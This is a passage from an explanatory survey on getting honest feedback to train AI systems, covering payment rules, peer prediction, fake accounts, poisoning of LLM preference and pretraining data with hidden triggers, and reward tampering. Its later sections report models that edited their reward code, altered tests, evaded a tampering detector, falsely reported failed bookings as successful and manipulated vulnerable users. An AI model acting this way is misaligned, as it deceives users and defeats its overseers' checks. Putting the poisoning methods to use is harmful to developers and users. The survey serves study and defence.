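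The scheme by Ben Yahmed and colleagues reaches this limit, apart from a loss that becomes small relative to the number of rounds.

1. The learner tries the suppliers in turn. It drops any supplier whose average report is clearly below the best one, allowing for chance.
2. It stays with the last remaining supplier for as long as that supplier's reports don't fall clearly below the second-best average from the trial period. If they do, the supplier loses both the work and its bonus.
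3. At the end, the learner pays bonuses. The winner gets back whatever it handed over above the second-best average, much as the winner of a second-price auction pays only the runner-up's bid. Each losing supplier gets a bonus that is larger the closer its reports came to the best.

The learner drops a supplier sooner and pays it a smaller bonus if it holds money back during the trial, so reporting everything is a supplier's best strategy at every point, whatever the others do. Over *T* rounds with *K* suppliers, the learner's loss against the second-best average is at most about √(*KT* log *T*), compared with a loss on the order of *T*^(2/3) under the earlier scheme.

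The learner gives up much of its reward to get honest reports, though. Suppose three suppliers earn an average of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in each round they work, over 10,000 rounds. The best one honestly hands over 0.9 a round and gets 0.3 of it back. The two losing suppliers' bonuses come to about 740. That leaves the learner with less than 5,300, so it finds the best supplier but gets only about what the second-best would have earned.

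The scheme also depends on the ban on overstating, so it wouldn't restrain an AI system that grades its own answers and can claim any score it likes. *COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) deals with overstatement when the learner can see how a choice turned out. In its model, sellers describe their own products and want the platform to recommend them as often as possible. The platform uses the other sellers' data to predict how satisfied customers should be with a product as described. It flags the seller if even a cautious version of that prediction exceeds a generous estimate of how satisfied customers really were. The method needs no payments. If the other sellers are honest, a seller can gain only on the order of √*T* extra recommendations out of *T* by lying, a share that approaches zero as *T* grows. But the method relies on evidence from customers that the sellers don't control,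 and the accuracy of its predictions depends on the other sellers' descriptions.

### Charging for influence

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that nobody pays anything. If reporters can pay for their influence, a rule can both maximise total reward and be strategyproof. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company maximises the members' total reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

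Without payments, honesty is almost never a group's best choice. If a group gives every answer some positive value but likes some answers more than others, it always gains by understating the value of its least favourite, because training then shifts the model towards answers the group likes better.

The remedy is a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, named after three economists. Each group pays for the harm that its presence does to everyone else:

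$$p_i = \max_{\theta} W_{-i}(\theta) - W_{-i}(\theta^*)$$

Here *W*₋ᵢ is the total reward of the other groups, minus the penalty, and θ* is the model that the company actually trains.

Leaving out the penalty, suppose six people want model A and four want model B, and getting the model they want is worth 1 to each person. The company trains A. Without the group of six, it would have trained B and the other four would have had a total reward of 4, so the six together pay 4 and come out 2 ahead. The group of four pays nothing because it doesn't change which model the company trains.

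If the group of four claims to have seven members, the company trains B, which is worth 4 to them. But they have to pay the 6 that the other group loses, so the lie costs them 2. Without payments, they would have gained 4.

Sun and colleagues tested two kinds of lie on Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta. A group could inflate its size or shift its reported preferences directly away from the other group's. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In another, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted good ones. Both lies gave the lying group a model it liked better, but once the payments were deducted, the group did best by reporting honestly in every case. However, the tests had only two groups, and the company chose from a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new one for each set of reports.

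Computing the payments exactly takes an extra training run for each group, to measure the reward the others would have received without it. Using checkpoints saved during the main run takes far less computation but no longer strictly guarantees honest reporting. The method also works only when the goal is a sum of the groups' rewards, so it can't maximise the reward of the worst-off group.

Collusion also defeats it. If the group of four splits into two pairs and each pair claims to have seven members, the company trains B. With either pair removed, the other pair's claim of seven would still beat the six, so neither pair appears to have changed the outcome and both pay nothing. A single party could do the same by registering twice. Even without collusion, the payments deter only people who care about the money, and someone with a large budget and a political aim may be willing to pay.

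### Paying reporters for predicting each other

VCG charges people who want to influence the agent, but many reporters care little about the agent and want to finish quickly. They need a reason to look carefully and say what they saw. Developers could pay for accuracy if they knew the right answers. When they don't, they can use peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005. It pays each reporter according to how well their report predicts another reporter's. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarises their result, honesty is an equilibrium even if nobody ever learns the truth, provided that everyone starts from the same beliefs. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing their own behaviour alone.

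Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers are good, and that each reporter who reads one gets the right impression 80% of the time. If you think an answer is good, the chance that another reporter thinks so too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The payment rule therefore converts your report of "good" into a forecast of 68% that the other report will be "good", and pays you

$$1 - (1 - q)^2$$

where *q* is the probability that your forecast gave to what the other reporter actually said. You get 0.90 if the two reports match and 0.54 if they don't. When the others are honest, an honest report earns 0.78 on average and a false one earns 0.65.

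But if everyone says "good" every time without reading anything, all the reports match and everyone earns 0.90. Nobody has a reason to start reading, because an honest "bad" would earn only 0.54.

Dasgupta and Ghosh in 2013, and Shnayder and colleagues in 2016, avoided this problem by comparing reports on many items. Their rule pays 1 for a match and subtracts the rate at which the two reporters would match by chance, estimated from their reports on other items. Honest reporters match 68% of the time, against 50% by chance, so they earn 0.18 on average. Reporters who always say "good" match every time, but their chance rate is also 100%, so they earn nothing.

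Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, reply that reporters can coordinate on something other than a fixed report. Suppose half of the answers are long, length is unrelated to quality, and everyone says "good" when an answer is long. Their reports always match on the same item but match only half the time on different items, so they earn 0.50, nearly three times as much as honest reporters. The table gives the average payments when all reporters behave the same way.

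| What everyone does | Scored forecast (2005) | Match minus chance (2013, 2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an honest impression | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Always says "good" | 0.90 | 0 |
| Says "good" if the answer is long | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Gao and colleagues show that no rule can fix this if it pays on the basis of reports alone and doesn't depend on knowing in advance how people's impressions are distributed. For any two kinds of impression such a rule could elicit, one pays at least as well as the other. If that one is the low-effort, irrelevant impression, honest reporting about quality can't be sure to pay best. If judging quality also takes effort, honest reporting pays strictly less once that effort is subtracted. Like the mirror world, this argument works because the reports don't show which kind of impression they came from.

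Gao and colleagues recommend occasional checks by a trusted evaluator instead. In the same example, suppose that reading an answer properly takes effort worth 0.03 to a reporter and that the evaluator is always right. A checked report earns 1 for a match with the evaluator, minus the chance rate. Before subtracting effort, an honest reporter then averages 0.30 on checked reports, and one who goes by length averages 0. If all the other reports earn a fixed sum, checking just over one report in ten makes a reporter better off being honest, whatever the other reporters do. If the other reports earn the match-minus-chance payment instead, the developers have to check about 56% before reporters are better off all being honest than all going by length.

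The paper proves the same ordering, under mild conditions, for every peer-prediction rule then known that works without advance knowledge of people's impressions. Adding peer prediction makes things worse because it rewards people for staying with the group, and the checks then have to outweigh that reward. It is less clear whether real people would coordinate like this. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments where people reported truthfully and one where they settled on uninformative answers.

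### Peer prediction with language models

Interest in these rules has revived because developers now need to judge models that may be more capable than any trusted evaluator. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a small language model to do the predicting. It estimates how probable model *t*'s answer is, then reads model *s*'s answer to the same question and estimates again. Model *s* earns

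$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

summed over all the other models. If its answer raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, it earns log 3, or about 1.1. The idea is that somebody who has solved a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while a wrong or evasive answer is less help in predicting a right one.

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with higher peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a conventional AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In separate tests, AI judges did worse than guessing at telling honest models from deceptive ones 5 to 20 times the judges' size. Peer prediction still worked when the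 size gap was more than a hundredfold.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. The apparent conflict with Gao and colleagues comes from the proof's assumption that each model has only one thing to report, the answer it believes. Models built on similar data share many other cues, including the wording of the question and popular misconceptions. The theorems also cover only one model deceiving while the rest are honest, not models that coordinate. The training experiment matches that assumption, since three of the four copies that supplied answers were honest. "Honest" here means reporting what the model believes, so a mistake that all the models share would earn a good score.

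*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses another score, built from a table of how often two models give each combination of answers. For yes-or-no questions, the score depends on the square of the table's determinant, which is the product of the two agreement rates minus the product of the two disagreement rates. With the same 80% accuracy as before, the determinant is 0.34² − 0.16², or 0.09. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero. The paper claims that honesty is then the best strategy whatever the other models do, but consistent lying scores just as well, because reversing every answer changes only the determinant's sign, which squaring removes. Models that all based their answers on length would have a determinant of 0.25 and so score higher than the honest models.

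All these schemes also assume that the reporters are looking at the same thing. When reports express taste, one person's honest view may be a poor guide to another's. If two reporters' tastes are unrelated, honest reports match no more often than chance, and the match-minus-chance rule gives them no reward for reading. If their tastes are opposed and they agree on only 32% of answers, each scores −0.18 for honesty, and either could score +0.18 by reporting the opposite of what they think. The determinant score avoids that penalty because it rewards any statistical link between the reports, but it too gives no reward when the tastes are unrelated.

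## Coordinated fake reporters

Nearly all the rules so far assume that each report comes from a different party. Developers can rely on this when they employ the reporters, but if anyone with an email address can open an account and vote, one person can submit many reports under different names. Fake reviews in marketplaces for AI agents work this way, as do the simulated attacks that researchers have run on Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X.

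### How many fakes it takes

Suppose the agent learns from the mean report, and the ten honest reporters score A at 0.8 and B at 0.5. An outsider who wants the agent to do B opens some accounts, each of which reports 0 for A and 1 for B.

| Fake accounts | Mean for A | Mean for B | Agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 | A |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.62 | tie |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.64 | B |

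A liar with one account fails, but the same liar with four accounts succeeds. In the totals, each honest reporter adds the true gap Δ to A's lead, and each fake takes 1 away from it. With *n* honest reporters, *f* fakes therefore win when

$$f > n\Delta$$

The outsider needs 301 fakes, about 23% of all accounts, to outweigh 1,000 honest reporters. If A were better by only 0.02, one fake would outweigh ten honest reporters. A median withstands more fakes, but it also fails once they outnumber the honest reporters.

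Comparisons are easier to manipulate than scores. In 1,000 choices between A and B, honest judges pick A about 574 times, so an attacker can put B ahead by adding 149 votes for it. An attacker who can alter the recorded choices needs to change only 75 from A to B, because each change takes a vote from A as well as giving one to B.

### Why accounts are hard to count

Computer scientists ran into this problem in peer-to-peer networks, which keep copies of a file on several computers so that no single hostile computer can destroy it. The copies give no protection if one attacker owns all the computers. Douceur (2002) named the attack in *The Sybil Attack* and asked how a participant could tell whether two strangers on a network are separate parties.

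Without outside help, the only direct way to test whether two reporters are separate parties is to give them a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two computational puzzles within a time limit. Douceur proved four results about such tests.

- The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with fifty times that participant's computing power can therefore pass as fifty.
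- The tests have to run at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker solves a puzzle under one name, reuses the same computer for the next name, and can go on for ever.
- Accepted participants could vouch for newcomers instead. But if a newcomer needs *q* vouchers, an attacker with *q* accepted names can bring in as many more as they like.
- Vouching fails even against a weak attacker if the honest participants test newcomers at different times. The attacker presents a different name to each group of *q* participants, and each group vouches for the name it tested. With 1,000 honest participants and five vouchers per newcomer, that makes 200 names.

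Douceur concluded that a large network can't prevent the attack without a central authority that confirms each participant's identity. Some systems depend on such an authority implicitly. For example, a system that allows one account per internet address relies on whoever hands out the addresses, and it loses its protection if addresses become easy to get.

A company that trains a chatbot can verify the identities of its paid labelers by checking their contracts, but verifying its users is harder. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, argue that most internet services would fail if they demanded proof of identity, because people strongly dislike giving it. CAPTCHAs stop a program from opening thousands of accounts, but not a person from opening a few by hand.

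### Rules that allow for false names

Conitzer and Yokoo therefore ask what a rule can achieve when people can use several names. They call a rule false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by using more than one. This is a much stronger requirement than strategyproofness. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, but if one voter prefers A and two prefer B, the first voter can add two false names and win by three votes to two.

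The rules in the previous section have the same weakness. The pessimistic median ignored the labeler who exaggerated the value of bullet points, but if that labeler used ten names, those names would outnumber the nine honest labelers and the median weight would be 1. A lottery that follows one labeler at random is also vulnerable, since someone with 91 of the 100 names wins 91% of the draws.

With two options, the best false-name-proof rule is to choose an option if every vote is for it and to toss a coin otherwise. A voter who disagrees with everyone else can force the coin toss with one honest vote, and casting more votes changes nothing. But if 100 people want A and one person wants B, A has only a 50% chance of being chosen. With more than two options, the best rule picks two at random and then does the same. A rule that is fully immune to false names therefore ignores nearly all the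 information in the reports.

The result assumes that names are free. If they cost something, the rule can let each vote change an option's chance of winning slightly. In one of Conitzer and Yokoo's examples, a tie gives A a 50% chance, and each vote by which A leads adds one percentage point. An extra name is worth at most 1% of what the voter would gain from winning. If winning is worth $100,000 to an attacker, names have to cost more than $1,000 each to deter the attack. If names cost only a little over $1, each vote may add no more than a thousandth of a percentage point, and an option needs a lead of 50,000 votes to be certain of winning.

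Another defence is to check some identities after the vote. Suppose A leads by 60 votes to 40. The organiser asks 41 of A's voters to prove who they are. Anyone who controls several of those names can prove only one of them, so the organiser removes the others and starts again with the remaining votes. A wins once 41 different people who voted for it have proved who they are, and nobody has to check the losing side. This method is harder to apply to a set of training comparisons, which has no single winning side. In general, the organiser must check at least two names in every group of reports through which one party could have gained. For a reward model, a developer would first have to identify those groups.

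Identity checks don't require anyone to know which answer is right, so they work as well for matters of taste as for matters of fact. In the earlier example, six reporters value A at 1.0 and B at 0.3, and four value A at 0.5 and B at 0.8. If one of the four opens 11 more accounts and gives the same sincere scores from each, the means become 0.64 for A and 0.66 for B, and the agent learns B. Each report accurately states what a real person likes, so inspecting the reports one by one would reveal nothing false. An identity check would catch the extra accounts, but it would not catch 11 real people paid to give those scores.

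### Poisoned votes in language models

Developers train chat models on votes from ordinary users as well as on comparisons by paid labelers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests a common belief that training on user votes is safe because the other votes should outweigh a few malicious ones. Its attacker can write prompts and vote answers up or down, as any user can, but can't write the answers or touch the training data.

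Most experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers checked the results on a Qwen model of the same size. Each main training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model state that an invented animal exists. Afterwards, the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal.

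| Attacker's access | Model chose the false statement |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5% |
| Prompts and votes, weaker version | 51% |
| Prompts and votes, stronger version | 65% |
| Direct access to the training data | 97% |

General ability hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at a test of general knowledge would not notice the attacks. The score on TinyMMLU, a short test of this kind, went from 63.2% to 62.9% under the attack with direct access and stayed around 60% under the attacks that used only votes.

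In the middle rows, the model chose the false statement about half the time, as it would by chance, so the weaker attack removed its preference for the truth without making it prefer the false statement. When the model had to answer in its own words, the false animal never appeared after training on up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it appeared in 16% of the answers. Insecure programming was easier to teach. After 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's programs contained the security flaw that the attacker wanted. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than overriding something it knows.

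The training method also mattered. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from single up or down votes. The researchers repeated the attack with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They report that the model chose the false option on 11% of the two-option questions and made false statements in 5% of free answers. They call these effects comparable to the main results, but the effects are much smaller.

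None of this shows how a deployed system would respond, because a provider may filter votes, limit how many it accepts from one account, or mix them with other training in ways that outsiders can't see. GPT-5 produced the attacker's false statement in 43% of attempts, so larger models will also write such material for a user to upvote, but the researchers didn't train GPT-5 on the votes. Fake accounts matter most where a provider limits votes per account. A provider can notice 200 odd votes from one user much more easily than one odd vote from each of 200 users.

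### Number or share

Two hundred votes make up a tenth of a small training set but a negligible share of a large one. A larger training set therefore protects a system if the attacker needs to control a certain share of the data, but not if a fixed number of examples is enough.

Early work suggested that an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr poisoned a reward model's preference data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Their trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. They needed to poison about 5% of the data, which would be 50,000 comparisons for a company with a million.

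Later results look worse for the defender. Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples of fake financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text before any feedback. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a trigger that made the models write gibberish. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

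Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of good answers. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. But they didn't test preference data, and further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors. They point out that earlier backdoor studies, including the one by Rando and Tramèr, didn't vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The 5% might therefore reflect a required number of poisoned examples rather than a required share.

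This differs from the A/B example, where the number of fakes had to grow with the number of honest reporters because every honest reporter judged A against B, and so worked against the fakes. Hillel and colleagues suspect that ordinary feedback is mostly unrelated to the attacker's subject and so can't cancel the poison. Hardly any honest user asks about an invented animal, and clean text doesn't contain a secret trigger.

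Theory supports this explanation. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who flips labels in a fixed set of comparisons, which then trains a simple kind of policy by DPO. Every comparison pulls the policy in some direction, and training ends where the pulls balance. Let *g*† be the total pull of the honest data, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, at the policy that the attacker wants. One flip changes the pull by a fixed amount of at most 2β, where β is a training setting, so the number of flips *F* has to satisfy

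$$F \geq \frac{\lVert g^{\dagger} \rVert}{2\beta}$$

If the pull is 10 and β is 0.1, the attacker must flip at least 50 comparisons. Extra comparisons raise this bound if they oppose the attacker's change, but comparisons on unrelated features don't change it. Because the attacker can only flip existing comparisons, the attack requires the data to already contain comparisons on the right subject.

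Yang and colleagues tested their algorithms on real preference data with 7 flips among 50 comparisons and 10 among 401. They picked the flips at random, took the resulting policy as the target, and checked whether the algorithms could find the flips, so these figures don't show how few flips a real attacker needs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) bases a defence on the same fixed effect of a flip. The defence drops or reweights comparisons and bounds how far any *K* flips can still distort the training, although dropping and reweighting also cause some distortion.

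Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, looked for savings in an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. In their analysis, a comparison affects the reward model only through the difference between the two answers' features. Put these differences side by side as the columns of a matrix Φ. If the original attack changes the labels by *z*, then another change *z*′ produces the same reward model whenever

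$$\Phi z' = \Phi z$$

When there are many more comparisons than features, many changes satisfy this equation, and the attacker can choose the one that needs the fewest flips. The method saved 20% to 30% of the flips with about 161,000 comparisons and 3,000 to 5,000 features, but none when there were fewer comparisons than features. Even with the largest saving, the attack needed about 5,600 flips, or 3.5% of the labels, and it lengthened answers by 27% instead of 55%. An attack on length probably needs so many flips because every answer has a length, so honest labels throughout the dataset also affect what is learned about length.

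The studies also measure success differently. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found few standard measures in this literature. The reported effects include gibberish after a trigger, a false answer to a two-option question and a 27% increase in length. These effects aren't directly comparable, so it makes little sense to rank the attacks by the percentage of data they used.

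The size of a dataset is therefore a poor guide to its safety for developers. If a rival casts the first 200 votes on answers about a company founded last week, a million honest votes on recipes and homework do little to stop the rival from skewing what a chatbot says about that company.

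## Agents that influence the reporters who reward them

So far, false reports have mostly come from reporters with something to gain. But honest reporters can also mislead an agent if its own actions affect what they report, whether or not it plans this, as when users give higher ratings to a chatbot that flatters them.

### Three ways to change a reward

Reward tampering is when an agent raises its observed reward by changing how that reward is produced, instead of doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of three ways an agent can do this.

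- **Changing the reward function.** Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score.
- **Changing the feedback that trains the reward function.** An agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer could write an update of its own. If the feedback consists of reports, the agent could pressure or charm the reporters.
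- **Changing what the reward function sees.** A self-driving car could find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. A coding agent could delete a failed test before the reviewer looks.

The paper treats the second route as a form of the first, because both end with the wrong reward function. It does not count exploiting a reward function without changing anything as tampering. For example, an agent is tampering if it persuades reporters to value length, but not if it writes long answers because reporters already overrate them.

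### When an incentive to tamper exists

Everitt and colleagues analyse these routes with causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram has a node for each of the agent's actions, each reward and each relevant fact about the world, and an arrow wherever one thing can directly affect another. Let *A* be an action, *S* the state of the world, Θ the reward function in use and *R* the observed reward. An ordinary agent can then raise its reward along two paths:

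$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

On the left, the agent acts in the world and the reward function scores the result, while on the right, the agent changes the reward function.

An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if it lies on a causal path from one of the agent's actions to a reward. Such a path makes an incentive possible but doesn't prove that there is one. If every path from it to the reward runs through the agent's own later actions, it can help the agent only as information, so the agent has no reason to change it except to make it more informative.

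The paper's running example is a small grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The agent can correct the reward function by visiting the user. It can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

| Design | How it values a plan | What it does |
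|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | By the rewards it will observe | Makes both payments positive and collects everything |
| Present reward function, expecting changes | By its present reward function, knowing that its later actions may follow another | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Present reward function, ignoring changes | By its present reward function, as if that will also guide its later actions | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and collects diamonds |
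| Direct learning | By its best estimate of what the user wants | Goes to the user, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward | By the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy | Collects diamonds |

The second design shows that removing one incentive can create another. The agent gains nothing from a more generous reward function, because it doesn't use future reward functions to score its plans. But a corrected reward function would change its later behaviour, so the agent protects the faulty one. The third design removes that incentive too, because the agent ignores the effect of corrections when it plans.

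The last two designs let the agent plan for corrections, but they need more knowledge. A direct learner treats reports as evidence about a true reward that it can't change. It never observes that reward, so it can't learn from experience how reports depend on it, and the designers have to tell it. If they describe reporters as choosing roughly rationally, the agent will misread reports that it has corrupted. The counterfactual design avoids this problem if the agent can predict how people would have reacted to the harmless policy. Both designs may still give the agent an incentive to get more information, possibly by interrogating the user.

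All these results assume that certain causal links are absent. For example, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read the reward function, the agent may gain by changing it to look cooperative. The analysis also assumes a single, fixed task.

To study the third route, the paper uses a grid where the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, as if taping pictures to its camera lens. An ordinary agent covers the whole view with them and walks to the goal area. One remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image, since an agent that taped on the pictures knows they aren't diamonds. This requires a reward function that reads the agent's beliefs correctly.

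Fake pictures also hinder this agent, because it needs the same camera to find its way. An agent judged by separate reporters can mislead them about its work without distorting its own observations.

### Judging one action and taking another

Most of these designs need an agent that plans with an explicit model of the world. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead make a small change to ordinary training that removes the incentive to tamper. The supervisor reports how much they approve of an action, taking its long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step.

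1. In situation *s*, the agent draws an action *a* from its policy. It also draws a second action *k* from the same policy, independently.
2. It carries out *a*, which leads to a new situation *s′*.
3. The supervisor reports their approval of *k*, written δ(*s*, *k*).
4. If *a* interfered with the reporting, the agent receives δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*, where *c* depends on *s′* but not on *k*.
5. The policy update makes *k* more or less probable according to the number received. It doesn't directly reinforce *a*.

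The proof takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The corruption *c* depends on the action taken, which the agent drew separately from *k*. The term with *c* is therefore the average of *c* times the average of ∇log π. The second average is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

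Suppose honest approval is 0.8 for action A and 0.5 for action B, and doing B also presses a button that adds 1 to the next score. An ordinary agent observes 0.8 for A and 1.5 for B, so it learns to do B. Under decoupled approval, an agent that does each action half the time presses the button half the time, whichever action the supervisor is judging. This adds 0.5 on average to both scores, making them 1.3 for A and 1.0 for B. The gap is still 0.3, so the agent learns to do A, even if the supervisor doesn't know the button exists.

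The guarantee fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising actions, which raise only their own later scores. Suppose doing B persuades the supervisor to add 1 to every later score for B but not for A. If the agent does B with probability *p*, B's average score is 0.5 + *p*, which exceeds A's 0.8 when *p* is above 0.3. An agent that starts by doing B half the time will learn B, while one that starts at 10% will learn A. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can tolerate such actions if they are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

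With a chatbot, decoupling would mean that users judge a different answer from the one they acted on. This would help if earlier flattery had put them in a generous mood, because the mood would raise the score of any answer, but not if the answer they are judging contains the flattery.

### The REALab experiments

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built REALab, a simulated 3D world for testing such methods. Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't tamper with. In REALab, the reward is the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push or carry away.

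In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then stands on a sensor to open a door and takes a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored value was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary agent with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
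| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a baseline for accidents. Decoupled approval matched it. (The two approval rows come from policy-gradient agents. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.)

Most of the improvement came before decoupling was added. An agent that maximises approval one step at a time won't walk across the room to reach the blocks, because the walk earns no approval. It tampers only when collecting apples brings it next to the blocks. Decoupling would matter more if doing the task well regularly gave the agent chances to tamper, as it does for an assistant that has to talk to its supervisor all day.

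Penalising an agent for detected tampering can teach it to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering and penalised the agent whenever the network flagged it. The network caught every case of tampering by a separate, ordinary agent. But an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off.

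No people took part in these experiments. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward, so it was accurate by design. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never took, and would have to give judgments far less often than the network did during the roughly 100 million steps of training. People's values could also change. Kumar and colleagues handle this by defining the true reward as what the user would want before any manipulation, so the earlier values count by definition.

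### Manipulating another agent's reporters

An agent can also gain by influencing the people who train a different agent. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate this with a game about two vaccines. There are two teams, each with a human and an AI assistant. Each human values the vaccines according to a private number θ between 0 and 1:

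$$R = \theta N_1 + (1 - \theta) N_2$$

Here *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of each vaccine produced. The humans say which vaccine they prefer, and the assistants learn what to make from these reports. The assistants can make either 90 of one type or 50 of each.

The assistant on one team can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the human on the other team hides their preference. That human does best by giving in, so their own assistant never learns what they want. Their assistant cannot prevent this by treating them differently, because the threat comes from outside the team.

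Ward and colleagues suggest having each assistant assume that the two humans want similar things. Making 90 of the first vaccine is worth 90θ and making 50 of each is worth 50, so the mixture is best for anyone whose θ lies between 4/9 and 5/9. If the assistants assume that the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18, and the humans name different vaccines, the assistants can infer that both values are within 1/18 of one half and that the mixture is best for both teams. The other human's honest answer is therefore useful to the first assistant, and that assistant does better by listening than by making threats.

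In a longer account of the work, Ward also proves that an observer can learn nothing about a person's values from their behaviour if a manipulator can make that person behave in any way and its choice of behaviour doesn't depend on those values. An observer who can't rule out manipulation has the same problem, even if none takes place.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the shared-values assumption offers only temporary protection, because the first assistant will eventually learn what its own user wants and no longer need the other human's answer. Ward agreed, and said he wasn't sure he endorsed the assumption. The assumption also fails if people want different things. The vaccine game is a worked example rather than an experiment.

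### Language models that tamper and flatter

Denison and colleagues (2024) looked for the same behaviour in language models in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained an Anthropic model on a series of tasks where dishonesty earned more reward. The early tasks rewarded agreement with a user's politics. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a later one, in which the model earned a high reward by giving a desirable answer and secretly changing a file to make that answer look true. In the final task, the model could edit the code that computed its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of these it also altered the tests that might have exposed the change. A model without this training never edited the reward code in 100,000 attempts. The behaviour was rare and the tasks were built to encourage cheating, but the model progressed from flattering users to rewriting its reward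 without being trained on the final task.

Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage users in harmful habits. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally. Checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss this manipulation. Adding safety data or filtering the training conversations with an AI judge sometimes helped, but sometimes made the manipulation subtler. The simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, or may respond to different kinds of manipulation.

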